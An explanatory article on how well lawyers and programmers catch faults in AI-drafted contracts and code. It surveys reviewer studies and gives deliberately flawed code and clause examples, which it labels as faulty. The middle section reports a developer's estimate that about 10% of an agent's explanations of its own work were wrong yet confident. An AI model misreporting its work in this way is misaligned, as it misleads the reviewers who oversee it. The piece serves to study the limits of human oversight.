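# Can human experts safely check contracts and code drafted by AI?

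## What does it take to check a contract or a program that an AI drafted?

Contracts and computer programs set out in advance what will happen later, such as who pays for a late delivery or which customer can open which file. Trained people used to write nearly all of them, and a second trained person often read them before anyone relied on them. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce many of the first versions. The lawyer or programmer who would once have written the text now reads it and decides whether it can be used. The text is a draft until somebody approves it, whether it is a single clause, a ten-line code change, or a whole agreement or program.

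Checking a draft can take far less work than writing one, or it can mean doing the same work again. That depends on the kind of fault in the draft and on whether anyone can test the draft before relying on it.

### How much AI systems already draft

The largest figures for code come from companies that build AI models, which count their own output and have a product to sell. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75%, all of it approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn. Anthropic, the laboratory that makes Claude, gives a higher number. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company was merging into its codebase in May. That figure covers lines that reached production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. (The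 90% or more that its executives have mentioned in public includes scripts and experiments.)

Other companies' claims run from about 20% to well over half, but Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, warns against ranking them, because some firms count new code, some shipped code and some any work in which AI assisted. Fortune (2026) reported an outside study in the journal *Science* that put the AI-written share of Python functions on GitHub, the main public host for software projects, at about 29% in the United States and lower elsewhere. That this is much lower than Anthropic's figure is not surprising, since GitHub holds the work of all kinds of programmers, while AI laboratories employ people who build these tools and use them all day.

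Two surveys cover legal work, but they measure how many professionals use AI rather than the share of contracts it wrote, so their results aren't directly comparable to the figures for code. Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) is based on answers from 1,514 professionals in several fields, collected in October and November 2025. It found that 41% of law firms and 47% of corporate legal departments used generative AI. Among the legal respondents who used it themselves, 80% did so for research and 74% for reviewing documents, but only 49% for drafting contracts. These numbers are probably too high, because Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers, took the sample from its own lists and screened out people unfamiliar with AI. A later Thomson Reuters survey, reported by Legaltech Monitor (2026), found that 74% of 1,816 professionals used AI tools several times a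 week, but it pools lawyers with accountants, auditors and others, and counts any kind of use.

### From instructions to signature, and from pull request to merge

A contract usually begins when a client or a sales manager tells a lawyer what the deal is, and the lawyer adapts a template or an old agreement to fit. In a larger company, somebody then compares the draft with the playbook, a written list of the terms the company accepts, its fallback positions and the terms it refuses. The other side's lawyers mark up the draft, and the two sides exchange versions until both accept the text. Someone reads the final version through, and people with the authority to bind each party sign it.

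Several readers therefore review a contract, but their interests differ. The other side's lawyer may read it more closely than anyone, but she does so for her own client. She will object to a clause that hurts him, but may well keep quiet about a gap that helps him.

A code change begins with a request or a bug report. A programmer, or an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps on its own), edits a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared code, with every altered line marked. Software then builds the program and runs a set of tests. One or more colleagues read the altered lines, ask questions, request corrections and approve the change. Someone then merges it, and users may be running it within the hour. At Anthropic, a version of Claude also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can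 merge.

Code review has uses besides finding bugs. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, list knowledge transfer, the training of newcomers, team awareness and governance. They built a theory from a large sample of programmers' blog posts and forum threads, which are evidence of opinions rather than measured effects. In this theory, review is the control point for agent-written code, and whether the agent helps or harms the software depends on the reviewers' expertise and on how the team organises the review process.

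### Two kinds of fault

In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, Williams (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in AI-assisted legal drafting. An error of commission is something wrong in the draft, such as an invented citation. Leaving out something the draft should contain, such as a binding precedent, is an error of omission. Williams is writing about court filings, but the distinction also applies to contracts and code.

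Suppose a company hires a supplier to run its payroll, and the company's lawyer asks an AI system to draft the contract. Clause 12 of the draft limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, say £60,000, and exempts "the indemnity in clause 9" from that limit. But clause 9 deals with invoices, and the indemnity is in clause 10. This is an error of commission, and anyone who turns to clause 9 will find it.

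The draft also lacks an exception for leaks of personal data. If the supplier loses the bank details of 4,000 employees and the damage comes to £2 million, the company can recover only £60,000. Nothing in the clause looks wrong, because it is well formed and limits of this kind are normal. To notice the gap, the reviewer has to ask the questions a careful drafter works through before writing clause 12: what data the supplier will hold, what could happen to it, how much that would cost and which party should pay.

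Now a program. The instruction is to let customers download their own invoices for up to 90 days, and the AI system produces this:

```
def download_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    invoice = find_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice.age_in_days < 90:
        raise Expired()
    return invoice.pdf
```

The comparison in the third line is backwards: the function refuses recent invoices and releases old ones. That is an error of commission, and one attempt to download last week's invoice exposes it. The error of omission is that the function never checks whose invoice it is. Any customer who types in another number gets somebody else's bill. A test in which a customer asks for her own invoice will pass once the comparison is right, because the missing check makes no difference to her. (There happens to be a clue here, since the function receives `user` and never uses it. In a change of several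 hundred lines there may be no clue, or nobody may spot it.)

Williams writes that "the only way to find" an omission in a legal draft "is to redo the work", and concludes that reviewing the output cannot find omissions even in principle. This is a little too strong for contracts and code. If the company's playbook lists a data-leak exception among the required terms, a junior lawyer can confirm in a minute that the draft lacks one. A team with a written rule that every download must check ownership can just as quickly confirm that the invoice function doesn't. These checks are quick because somebody already worked out what was required and wrote it down. Williams's point still holds for requirements that nobody wrote down, and an unusual deal or a new piece of software has many of them.

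### Counting what gets through

Risk analysts, as Williams explains, break a failure down into how often it happens, how severe it is and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. How often and how likely to be caught combine into a simple count. Call a fault that passes review and goes into use an escaped error, and call the share of faulty drafts that a reviewer recognises as faulty the detection rate. Then

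$$\text{escaped errors} = \text{number of drafts} \times \text{share that are faulty} \times (1 - \text{detection rate}).$$

If 10% of 100 drafts are faulty and a reviewer catches 60% of the faulty ones, she approves 100 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 4 faulty drafts. (The formula counts each faulty draft once, however many faults it has.) She knows about the six she caught, but the four she missed look to her like the 90 sound drafts she also approved.

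The number of drafts matters as much as the reviewer's skill. If the number of drafts doubles, she must catch 80% of the errors to keep the number she misses at four. AI tools increase the number of drafts more directly than they change anything else in this calculation. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a seller of AI review tools. Half of the respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by 25% or more.

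A better drafting system lowers the share of faulty drafts, but the benefit can be smaller than it looks, because the faults it removes may be ones the reviewer would have caught anyway. As an extreme example, suppose that 10 of every 100 drafts were faulty and the reviewer caught six of them. A new model then removes five of the six faults she used to catch and none of the four she used to miss. Only 5% of drafts are now faulty, but she catches one of the five, so her detection rate has dropped from 60% to 20% and four errors still get through.

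An average detection rate can also hide a split between the two kinds of fault. Imagine 1,000 drafts with 100 faulty ones, 60 containing an error of commission and 40 an error of omission. A reviewer who catches 54 of the 60 and 6 of the 40 has the same 60% rate as before, yet 34 of her 40 escaped errors are omissions. (These numbers are invented.)

The formula leaves out false alarms and the severity of errors. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless. Williams therefore pairs the share of wrong output that people catch with the share of correct output they accept.

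### When checking is easier than drafting

Some claims are quick to check even if they took a long time to produce. Looking up whether a court case exists takes a minute. A test that took an hour to write runs in a second and can be rerun after every later change. Williams describes a benchmark in which AI citation checkers reliably caught what he calls self-announcing failures, such as cases that do not exist or names that do not match. They did not reliably catch wrong page references or real cases that the brief misdescribed. To catch a misdescription, someone has to read the case and understand the argument, which uses up most of the time saved.

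Unstated intent causes the same trouble. The invoice instruction allowed 90 days, which could run from the date of issue or the date of payment. If the person who asked never said which, the reviewer can't find the answer in the draft or the instruction, and if she assumes "issue", she will approve a draft that makes the same assumption. She has to ask that person, as a human drafter would probably have done while writing.

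A reviewer also has to read related documents or code outside the draft, which may be much longer than the draft itself. A payroll contract may be subject to an older master agreement that defines "confidential information" differently and prevails in a conflict. The invoice function may be correct by itself and still leak files because another module keeps copies of every download at a public address. Someone who writes the contract or the function by hand learns much of this context while writing, but a reviewer of an AI draft often starts without it. In the survey that Kerner reports, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

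In an opinion post, the software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that generating code now takes almost no effort while verifying it still takes a lot, and that plausible-looking code is harder to review than obviously wrong code. The second claim seems right for the examples above, since the lawyer would have stopped to think about liability if clause 12 had been garbled instead of tidy.

Williams says that human review of some AI outputs takes as much work as producing them anew. A lawyer in that position can decline the task or do it without the tool. She can have the output fully verified, or verify what she can and accept the remaining risk. She can also give the AI system only the parts of the job whose output she knows how to check, which seems like the best option when the work can be divided.

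### How faults come to light

Faults in a program can show up before or after it reaches users. Some stop it from building, others make a test fail, and others crash it in front of a customer, who complains the same day. The team can then release a correction to everyone without asking anybody's permission. This is the great advantage of code, but it applies only to faults that cause a visible failure. The missing ownership check is a silent defect. The draft looks correct, passes the available tests and works for every honest customer, perhaps for years, until somebody tries another customer's invoice number. A correction will stop strangers from reading more bills, but it can't undo the leaks that have already happened.

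A lawyer can't test a contract by running it, as a programmer can with a program. The nearest equivalent is to imagine events, such as the supplier losing the data or going bankrupt, or the buyer stopping payment, and trace which clauses would apply. This works only for events the lawyer thinks of. After signature, faults surface when something goes wrong between the parties, or when an outsider reads the contract, such as a bank considering a loan. That may be years later, after the people who negotiated the deal have left. Many faulty clauses never matter because the contract ends without anyone needing to look at them, but then the lawyer who missed the fault never learns of it.

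A contract is also harder to repair. An amendment needs the agreement of the other party, who by then has good reason to keep the contract as it stands. A court may correct an obvious slip like the reference to clause 9, but it is much less likely to add a data-leak exception that the parties might have left out on purpose.

For code, bug reports and incidents give a partial count of the escaped errors in the formula, but that count always omits silent defects. For contracts, hardly anyone can count escaped errors from experience, so an estimate has to come from experiments in which researchers plant known faults in drafts and see how many of them the reviewers find.

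### Safe compared with what?

Human checking of AI drafts counts as safe here if, for the same work, it lets through no more errors, and no more serious ones, than when people check drafts written by other people. This standard is more useful than requiring zero errors, which contracts and programs didn't achieve before AI either. Williams likewise says that an evaluation of legal AI must establish, among other things, whether a tool outperforms the status quo at a defined task. Severity needs separate attention because, as Williams notes, a single invented citation in a filed brief is a different kind of failure from a 5% miss rate in sorting documents.

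The older arrangement was not very strict. Agarwal and colleagues found that about 14% of merged human-written pull requests in their sample of public GitHub projects had no human review whatever. Anthropic went back over the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and estimated that an AI reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them, in code by engineers whom the company counts among the best in the world at such work. (All those bugs had escaped by definition, so the exercise gives no detection rate for the engineers, who may have caught many others.)

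The comparison has to hold the work constant, because a company can keep the same rate of faults per draft and still release twice as many faults if it produces twice as many drafts. It also has to include the drafter. When a person writes and a colleague reviews, two people have thought about the problem. When an AI system writes, there may be only one, and that person may also have given the instructions. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who set the agent to work was the sole examiner of 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, against a comparable figure of 21.5% for human-written ones. They also found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human level of 14% by early 2026, but they warn that such trends can reverse under equally defensible choices of analysis. Whether the rate of independent review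 for agents' work is above or below the human rate depends on whether the developer who wrote the prompt counts as a reviewer or as the author.

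## How many faults do programmers catch in AI-written code?

Programmers missed faults in each other's code long before AI systems wrote any. The number they missed depended a good deal on how they reviewed the code, and most software teams today review code much less formally than the teams researchers measured in the 1970s.

### What reviewers caught before AI

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a formal procedure that teams at IBM used to check programs. A team usually had four members: the designer, the programmer who turned the design into code, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from another project. Each member first studied the material alone, using a checklist of common errors. Then they met, and one of them explained the logic, covering every branch at least once, while the team looked for errors. They wrote down each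 error and left the repair for later. Fagan advised stopping after two hours, because most teams found fewer errors after that.

It was slow work. For operating-system code, Fagan's planning figures were 125 lines an hour for private study and 150 lines an hour for the meeting. At those rates a 300-line change takes each person about 4.4 hours, and a team of four nearly 18 hours. (An ordinary business program went four to six times faster.)

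The business program came from the insurer Aetna, and inspections there found 82% of the errors discovered between the design stage and the end of six months' use. Testing found the other 18%, and users found none. The true detection rate may have been lower, since the total excludes defects nobody had noticed by then, and one small program in a paper by the method's advocate is thin evidence. But most of the logic errors in that count were omissions rather than incorrect code, so readers can find omissions, at least when they know what to look for. Fagan's checklist for logic opens with many questions about what might be missing, such as whether the program stores a value after calculating it.

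Most teams have since moved to pull requests, which one or two colleagues read when they have time. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and sorted hundreds of review comments by hand. People reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the researchers found that the reviews had less to do with defects than expected. Reviewers' central task was understanding the change, and the tools of the time gave them little help with it.

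*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Beller and colleagues, which found that only 15% of the changes programmers made in response to reviews affected what the program did. The rest improved such things as its structure and documentation. The 15% doesn't measure the share of faults that reviewers caught, because they could have caught every functional fault and the figure would still be low if the code had few to begin with. Fagan's 82% would also be an unfair standard for a lone reviewer of AI-written code, since it took a team, a checklist and several hours.

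### A fault that the tests miss

Suppose a restaurant app needs a function that splits a bill. The instruction says that amounts are in whole pence, that nobody should pay over a penny more than anyone else, and that the shares must add up to the total. An AI system writes this:

```
def split_bill(total, people):
    share = round(total / people)
    return [share] * people
```

The tests split £30 between three people and £10 between four, and both pass. But if three people share £10, the function charges them £3.33 each and the restaurant is a penny short.

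A reviewer can miss this fault, or fail to fix it, in several ways. She might rerun the tests, which gives her no new information. She might try a table with no people, which is a sensible test, but the crash it causes is unrelated to the missing penny. She might try £10 between three, see three equal shares of 333 pence and approve the function because the result looks fair. She might notice the missing penny but tell the AI system to round up, so that the three friends pay £10.02. To get it right, she has to remember that the shares must add up to the total, pick a total that doesn't divide evenly, add up the shares, and find a repair that works, such as handing out the leftover pennies one at a time.

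### Thirty-six programmers and 71 silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied faults of this sort by giving 36 people an AI coding agent and six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. Each task called for a single function, which the agent wrote directly into the participant's file. The researchers controlled what the agent wrote so that, in each round, one function was correct, one had a silent defect and one failed visibly, for instance by returning an empty list. Participants had to get every function through automatic checks before handing it in. The correct function and the one with the silent defect passed, while the one that failed visibly triggered a comment explaining the problem.

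The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could reread the requirements at any time, read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, or question the agent. They easily noticed the visible failures, since they couldn't move on until the checks passed.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. They recognised four more but did not repair them, so they detected 45% in total. In a real project, the 43 functions they failed to fix would have gone into use.

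The average hides large differences between the six faults. The counts and confidence ratings here come from Dissanayake and colleagues:

| What the function did wrong | Participants who fixed it | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged two classes when one began just as the other ended | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Kept a machine's first status reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
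| Kept the first request on a waiting list instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Ignored refunds when adding up a bill | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The hardest fault to catch was one wrong symbol, a "less than or equal to" where the program needed "less than". The easiest was the refund fault, perhaps because anyone who reads that a function handles refunds will think to try one. With a dozen people per fault, these rates are rough, and a different set of six faults could easily have moved the average from 39% to 20% or 60%.

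### What they checked

Few participants simply waved the code through. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory checks, and the trouble lay in what they did. Dissanayake and colleagues traced each case step by step, and the 43 failures break down like this:

- In 6, the participant relied on the compulsory checks alone.
- In 23, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work.
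- In 5, the participant tested for a real risk, but not the one that mattered.
- In 5, the participant produced output that exposed the fault and didn't recognise it.
- In 4, the participant recognised the fault but didn't repair it.

In about two-thirds of the failures, nobody had tried anything specific to the task. One participant who did better noticed that the supplied example didn't test the rule about capital letters, wrote a test for it, and found that the function failed.

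The researchers use these results to separate three kinds of oversight that people tend to treat as one. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful the reviewer thinks she was. Behavioural oversight is what an observer could see her do, such as opening the requirements or running the code. Effective oversight means that she found the fault and fixed it. The reviewer who tests a £10 split between three people and approves the result has done well on perceived and behavioural oversight but still let the fault through. A company that logs how often its programmers open files and run tests measures only behavioural oversight.

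Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had fixed the fault. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the fault and 4.12 when they hadn't. Seeing their first-round results didn't make participants' second-round ratings more accurate.

A second question, about how thoroughly they had checked, was a little more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. But the ratings are useful only for comparing one person's answers with each other, because people who generally rated themselves highly didn't check any more than the others.

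Participants also spent longer on the defects they caught (10.8 minutes) than on those they missed (5.8 minutes), though some of that difference must be repair time. They spent a smaller share of their time typing when they caught a defect. The researchers think participants may have used the pauses to read and think, but measurements of eye movement and heart rate did not reliably show who was about to catch a fault.

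### Who did better, and when

Participants who rated themselves more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures mean little, but the direction is what one would expect. Experience of working with AI agents made no measurable difference, so companies may be wrong to hope that their staff will get better at checking AI-written code simply by using more of it. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident, so a manager couldn't have identified the weak reviews by asking participants how confident they were.

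Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They made about as many checks in both rounds but targeted them better in the second. Between rounds they had seen how their first three solutions did, and one said afterwards that the result had made them suspect a trap. The first-round figure is probably the better guide to ordinary work, because reviewers seldom learn so quickly what they missed. The second-round figure shows that people of the same skill can do much better when they have a reason to look for faults.

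A visible failure may briefly give programmers a reason to look for silent defects. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### How far the 39% carries over

Some features of the experiment probably made the rate too low. The participants were aged 19 to 35, most rated themselves intermediate, and none had seen the code before. Nothing depended on the outcome, and one participant said they would have checked more if the tasks had mattered. A senior engineer reviewing a change to her own payment system has more reason to concentrate and knows more about what could go wrong.

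Other features probably made it too high. Each task was a single function, with all its requirements on one page. Real changes are often larger and spread over several files, and their requirements are less complete. Agarwal and colleagues note that the size and spread of a change affect how many defects reviewers find.

The planted faults may not resemble those that AI systems make in 2026. All six were small slips in logic that broke a written rule. Dissanayake and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions, which found a different kind of failure, where what the agent understood, did or reported didn't match what the developer wanted. A reviewer can't find such a mismatch by comparing the code with the page of requirements if the requirements differ from what the developer wanted in the same way.

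The rate would also fall if better models first stopped making the faults that are easiest to catch. Without the three faults that participants fixed most often, the rate in this study would have been 22% instead of 39%. Whether models improve in that order is an open question.

The experiment's biggest limitation is that participants never checked human-written code, so we can't tell from it whether they would have caught more of the same faults in a colleague's work.

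### What changes when reviewers think an AI wrote the code

Khojah and colleagues came closer to that comparison. They asked 32 software professionals from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years' experience, to review four short Python files while a camera tracked their eyes. People had written all the code before ChatGPT was released, except for faults that the researchers added. But in two of the files, a label said that an AI tool had generated certain passages and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so any difference between the groups must come from what people believed about the code or from reading the label.

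The label made people look longer. It added about five seconds on six fairly complicated lines that took about 15 seconds to read, and 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line passage. It made little difference on very short or simple passages.

Khojah and colleagues also measured how far the eye jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. The jumps were about the same length whether or not the code was labelled as AI-written, even though many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. The researchers conclude that reviewers spent more time on AI-labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly.

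This conclusion goes a little further than the data. Someone who reads a passage twice with equal care doubles her reading time without changing the length of her jumps, and most people would call that more thorough. Participants probably also spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt. Counting the added faults that people found in each version would settle the matter, but the researchers didn't do this, and they told participants in advance that nobody would score their performance.

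In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said that they applied the same criteria to all the code. The other twelve adjusted their criteria to the mistakes they expected. Those who trusted AI tools more expected sound logic and untidy style, so they concentrated on readability and conventions, while those who trusted them less looked for logical errors. A reviewer in the more trusting group could spend extra time improving the bill splitter's variable names and still approve it without noticing that its total was a penny short.

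### Shortcuts at work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents at work. Most had at least seven years of programming experience and used agents every day. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, record what the developers said they did, so they don't measure how many faults the developers missed.

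Several developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. One said that reading test results was easier than going through the code. Another argued that nobody would need to look at the code at all if people could guarantee that the tests captured exactly what the product manager wanted. That is true, but such a guarantee is hard to give. To write the test that exposes the missing penny, somebody has to think of a total that doesn't divide evenly, which was the hard part of the review.

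Some developers reviewed the agent's plan instead of its code. They agreed on the plan with the agent beforehand, sometimes after long discussion, and then assumed the agent had followed it. Others skimmed function names or the agent's summary of its changes for anything odd. Developers also tended to trust code that used a library or language they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he or she hadn't known a month before, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

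That last habit is the most worrying because people then check least effectively where they know least. The others are easier to defend. Dhanorkar and colleagues see all of these shortcuts as necessary when there is more output than anyone can read in full, and developers adjusted them to the stakes. One was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Another read and approved every line because the code was part of a larger system, and colleagues made decisions that relied on knowing exactly how it worked.

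### Why the faults get through

The bill splitter is as tidy as the liability clause in the payroll contract, and nothing in it shows the reviewer where to slow down. Strange code can still attract attention, especially when it comes from AI. A game developer in Khojah and colleagues' experiment said that strange code from an AI tool immediately looked suspicious, while strange code from a person probably had a reason behind it. But none of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks needed to look strange, since code can treat a refund as a cancellation and still be neatly written.

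An agent's explanations of its own choices may also be unreliable. If a colleague had written the bill splitter, the reviewer could ask her what happens to the leftover penny, and she would either know or realise that she had forgotten it. An agent will answer too, but one developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the agent's explanations were wrong, and said that it sounded confident all the same. Other developers found that they understood agent-written code only superficially because they hadn't written it. One compared it to reading somebody else's handwriting.

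Reviewers can use the prompt to answer some of the questions they would otherwise ask the code's author, though it contains only what its writer thought to mention. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, 14 reviewers used the prompt. Some compared the code with it line by line, as if it were a specification, and one asked the person who had submitted the change whether a discrepancy was intentional.

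Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking. For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers, half of them students, work on their own projects for an hour each. They divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, 808 of which involved an AI tool. In 102 of those 808, they found what they call suggester preference, a category that includes automation bias, and ten of the 14 developers showed it at least once. One developer building a web dashboard didn't want to deal with the page layout himself, so he pasted in ChatGPT's complete solution without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another AI tool. He stopped after seven minutes, when he had a version that ran without an error message.

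A related habit, choosing a quick result at the risk of trouble later, was even more common. Thirteen of the 14 developers did this, across 156 of the AI-related actions, often accepting code because it ran. Like treating passed tests as proof that code is correct, accepting code because it runs catches faults that cause visible errors but misses silent ones.

Anchoring means sticking too closely to the first idea one meets. Zhou and colleagues recorded it in 76 AI-related actions. One developer copied ChatGPT's code for reading a file, got an error and kept rerunning the code, blaming the software environment, until she noticed that the file path was wrong. Anchoring can be harder to notice in a review because there is no error message to interrupt it. Once the reviewer of the bill splitter has read `total / people`, she is thinking about division, and it may not occur to her to check whether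 the shares add up. If she had written the code herself, she might early on have tried a total that doesn't divide evenly.

It is less clear how much damage these biases do than how often they occur. Zhou and colleagues decided from the recordings which actions were biased, and a biased action can still turn out well. Developers later undid or discarded 29.8% of the biased AI-related actions and 29.5% of all AI-related actions, so bias in general hardly predicted a reversal. Anchoring was an exception, with 43% of those actions reversed. Reversals also include only the mistakes that developers noticed within the hour, so they leave out silent defects that nobody saw.

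## How many faults do lawyers catch in AI-drafted contracts?

Nobody appears to have tested lawyers on AI-drafted contracts the way Dissanayake and colleagues tested programmers on AI-written functions. Researchers and software companies have instead measured how well AI systems draft contracts, and how well they find problems in contracts that somebody else drafted. Those results don't show that lawyers can safely check AI drafts, though people often quote them as if they did. A tool can draft better than most lawyers and still make mistakes that its users overlook, and its success at finding problems doesn't show how well a lawyer would find them without it.

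### How well AI systems draft contracts

In the broadest recent comparison, LegalBenchmarks.ai gave 30 drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. Practising lawyers supplied the tasks, which ranged from basic clauses to complex commercial arrangements. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes the results and names no funder. The researchers counted a draft as reliable if it was factually accurate and legally adequate, which they judged using both automated scoring against preset criteria and expert review.

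The lawyers' first drafts were reliable 56.7% of the time, almost the same as the AI average of 57%. Individual AI tools ranged from 44% to 73.3%. The best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced only one more reliable draft than the best lawyer, who reached 70% (22 drafts against 21, assuming this lawyer did all 30 tasks).

People and tools made different mistakes. One lawyer wrote "9%" in a penalty clause where the instructions called for 10%, and every AI tool got that figure right. On a task that combined a template, a term sheet and some emails, only the human lawyer copied the company details correctly from a screenshot. On tasks with high legal risk, specialised legal tools included an explicit warning in 83% of their drafts and general-purpose tools in 55%, while the lawyers included none. The test may partly explain the lawyers' result, since a lawyer at work might raise such a doubt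 by phone instead of in the draft. The tools are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher.

A randomised trial in Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), *AI-Powered Lawyering*, comes a little closer to review, because it graded what people handed in after working with AI. Each of 127 law students did six assignments, two with o1-preview (an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers), two with Vincent AI (a legal tool that looks up sources), and two without AI. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that the graders worked blind. Both tools made students faster on five assignments and improved the quality of four. The only contract, a non-disclosure agreement, was not among those four.

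The students' finished work contained 11 hallucinations (invented facts or sources) when they used o1-preview and three when they used Vincent, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). If every student finished, the 11 are spread over about 254 assignments. Most of them were probably model errors that the students missed. The published counts leave out hallucinations that students noticed and deleted. The model may have produced 12 hallucinations or 200, so we can't tell what share the students caught.

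### How well AI systems spot problems in contracts

Companies that sell contract software have run many of these tests. In 2018 LawGeex tested its own product against 20 experienced corporate lawyers on non-disclosure agreements, and Above the Law's *Study Confirms* (2018) reported that the software won. Another company, Onit, published *Better Call GPT* in 2024. *Better Bill GPT*, a follow-up by the same team (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), reports that the earlier study found AI reviewed contracts about as accurately as people, in much less time and at much lower cost.

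The newer tests have similar weaknesses. Ivo, which sells a contract review tool, asked three senior attorneys to judge markups by its own product, by Claude for Word and by one lawyer at a large American firm. It reported that its product did about as well as the lawyer and much better than Claude. Ivo calls the study independent but ran it itself, and one lawyer is a very small sample of the profession. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* compares several companies' tools with a group of lawyers on seven tasks, including contract markup. LexisNexis withdrew its tool from those parts of the study, and if companies can withdraw, the published scores may favour the tools that did well. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) covers 3,282 head-to-head reviews by 11 AI models and concludes that general-purpose AI gets the most important provisions wrong. LegalOn sells a specialised product,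 so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

University researchers have built harder tests, but most don't include lawyers for comparison. In *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues used AI to plant faults in more than 7,500 contracts. They removed necessary terms, changed the meaning of defined words, broke cross-references and made clauses contradict each other or the law. Then they asked four AI models whether each contract contained a fault.

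In one group of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the four models, flagged 95.8% of those from which the researchers had removed something, but only 49.6% of its flags were correct. About half of the contracts in that group were sound, so flagging every contract without reading any would have worked about as well. All four models were small or old by today's standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

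### Three faults in a supply agreement

Suppose a company that makes food mixers buys electric motors from a factory overseas, and shares its unreleased designs so that the motors will fit. The buyer's lawyer gives an AI system the deal terms and the company's usual template. The draft runs to 30 pages and includes these provisions:

> **1.1** "Delivery" means the arrival of the Goods at the Buyer's factory.
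>
> **6.2** Within two days after Delivery, the Supplier shall tell the Buyer the name of the ship and the expected date of arrival.
>
> **6.3** The Buyer may reject faulty Goods within ten days after Delivery.
>
> **10.1** The Supplier shall keep the Buyer's designs confidential.
>
> **11.1** The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed the price paid in the previous twelve months, except for fraud, or for death or personal injury caused by negligence.
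>
> **14.1** Either party may end this Agreement at any time on 30 days' written notice.
>
> **Schedule 3, paragraph 4.** In return for the discount, this Agreement shall run for at least 24 months, and neither party may end it earlier except for a serious breach by the other.

Clause 1.1 defines "delivery" as the motors' arrival, but in clause 6.2 the word only makes sense if it means the moment they leave the supplier, because there would be no point in telling the buyer when to expect motors that had already arrived. If a court applied that second meaning to clause 6.3 and the voyage took three weeks, the buyer's right to reject faulty motors would run out while they were still at sea. A reader may miss the conflict because each sentence is sensible by itself and "delivery" is too ordinary a word to seem worth looking up.

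Clause 11.1 has the same kind of gap as the payroll contract. Its limit on liability makes no exception for the promise of secrecy in clause 10.1, so if the supplier leaks the designs to a rival, the buyer can recover at most a year's payments. The exceptions for fraud and injury make this omission harder to notice, because they suggest somebody has already thought about what the limit should exclude.

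The conflict between clause 14.1 and the schedule is probably the easiest of the three to find. Both provisions are explicit and deal with how to get out of the deal, which most clients ask about. The reader only has to remember clause 14.1 when she reaches the schedule. But she will miss the conflict if she leaves the schedules to the purchasing team because they are full of prices and quantities.

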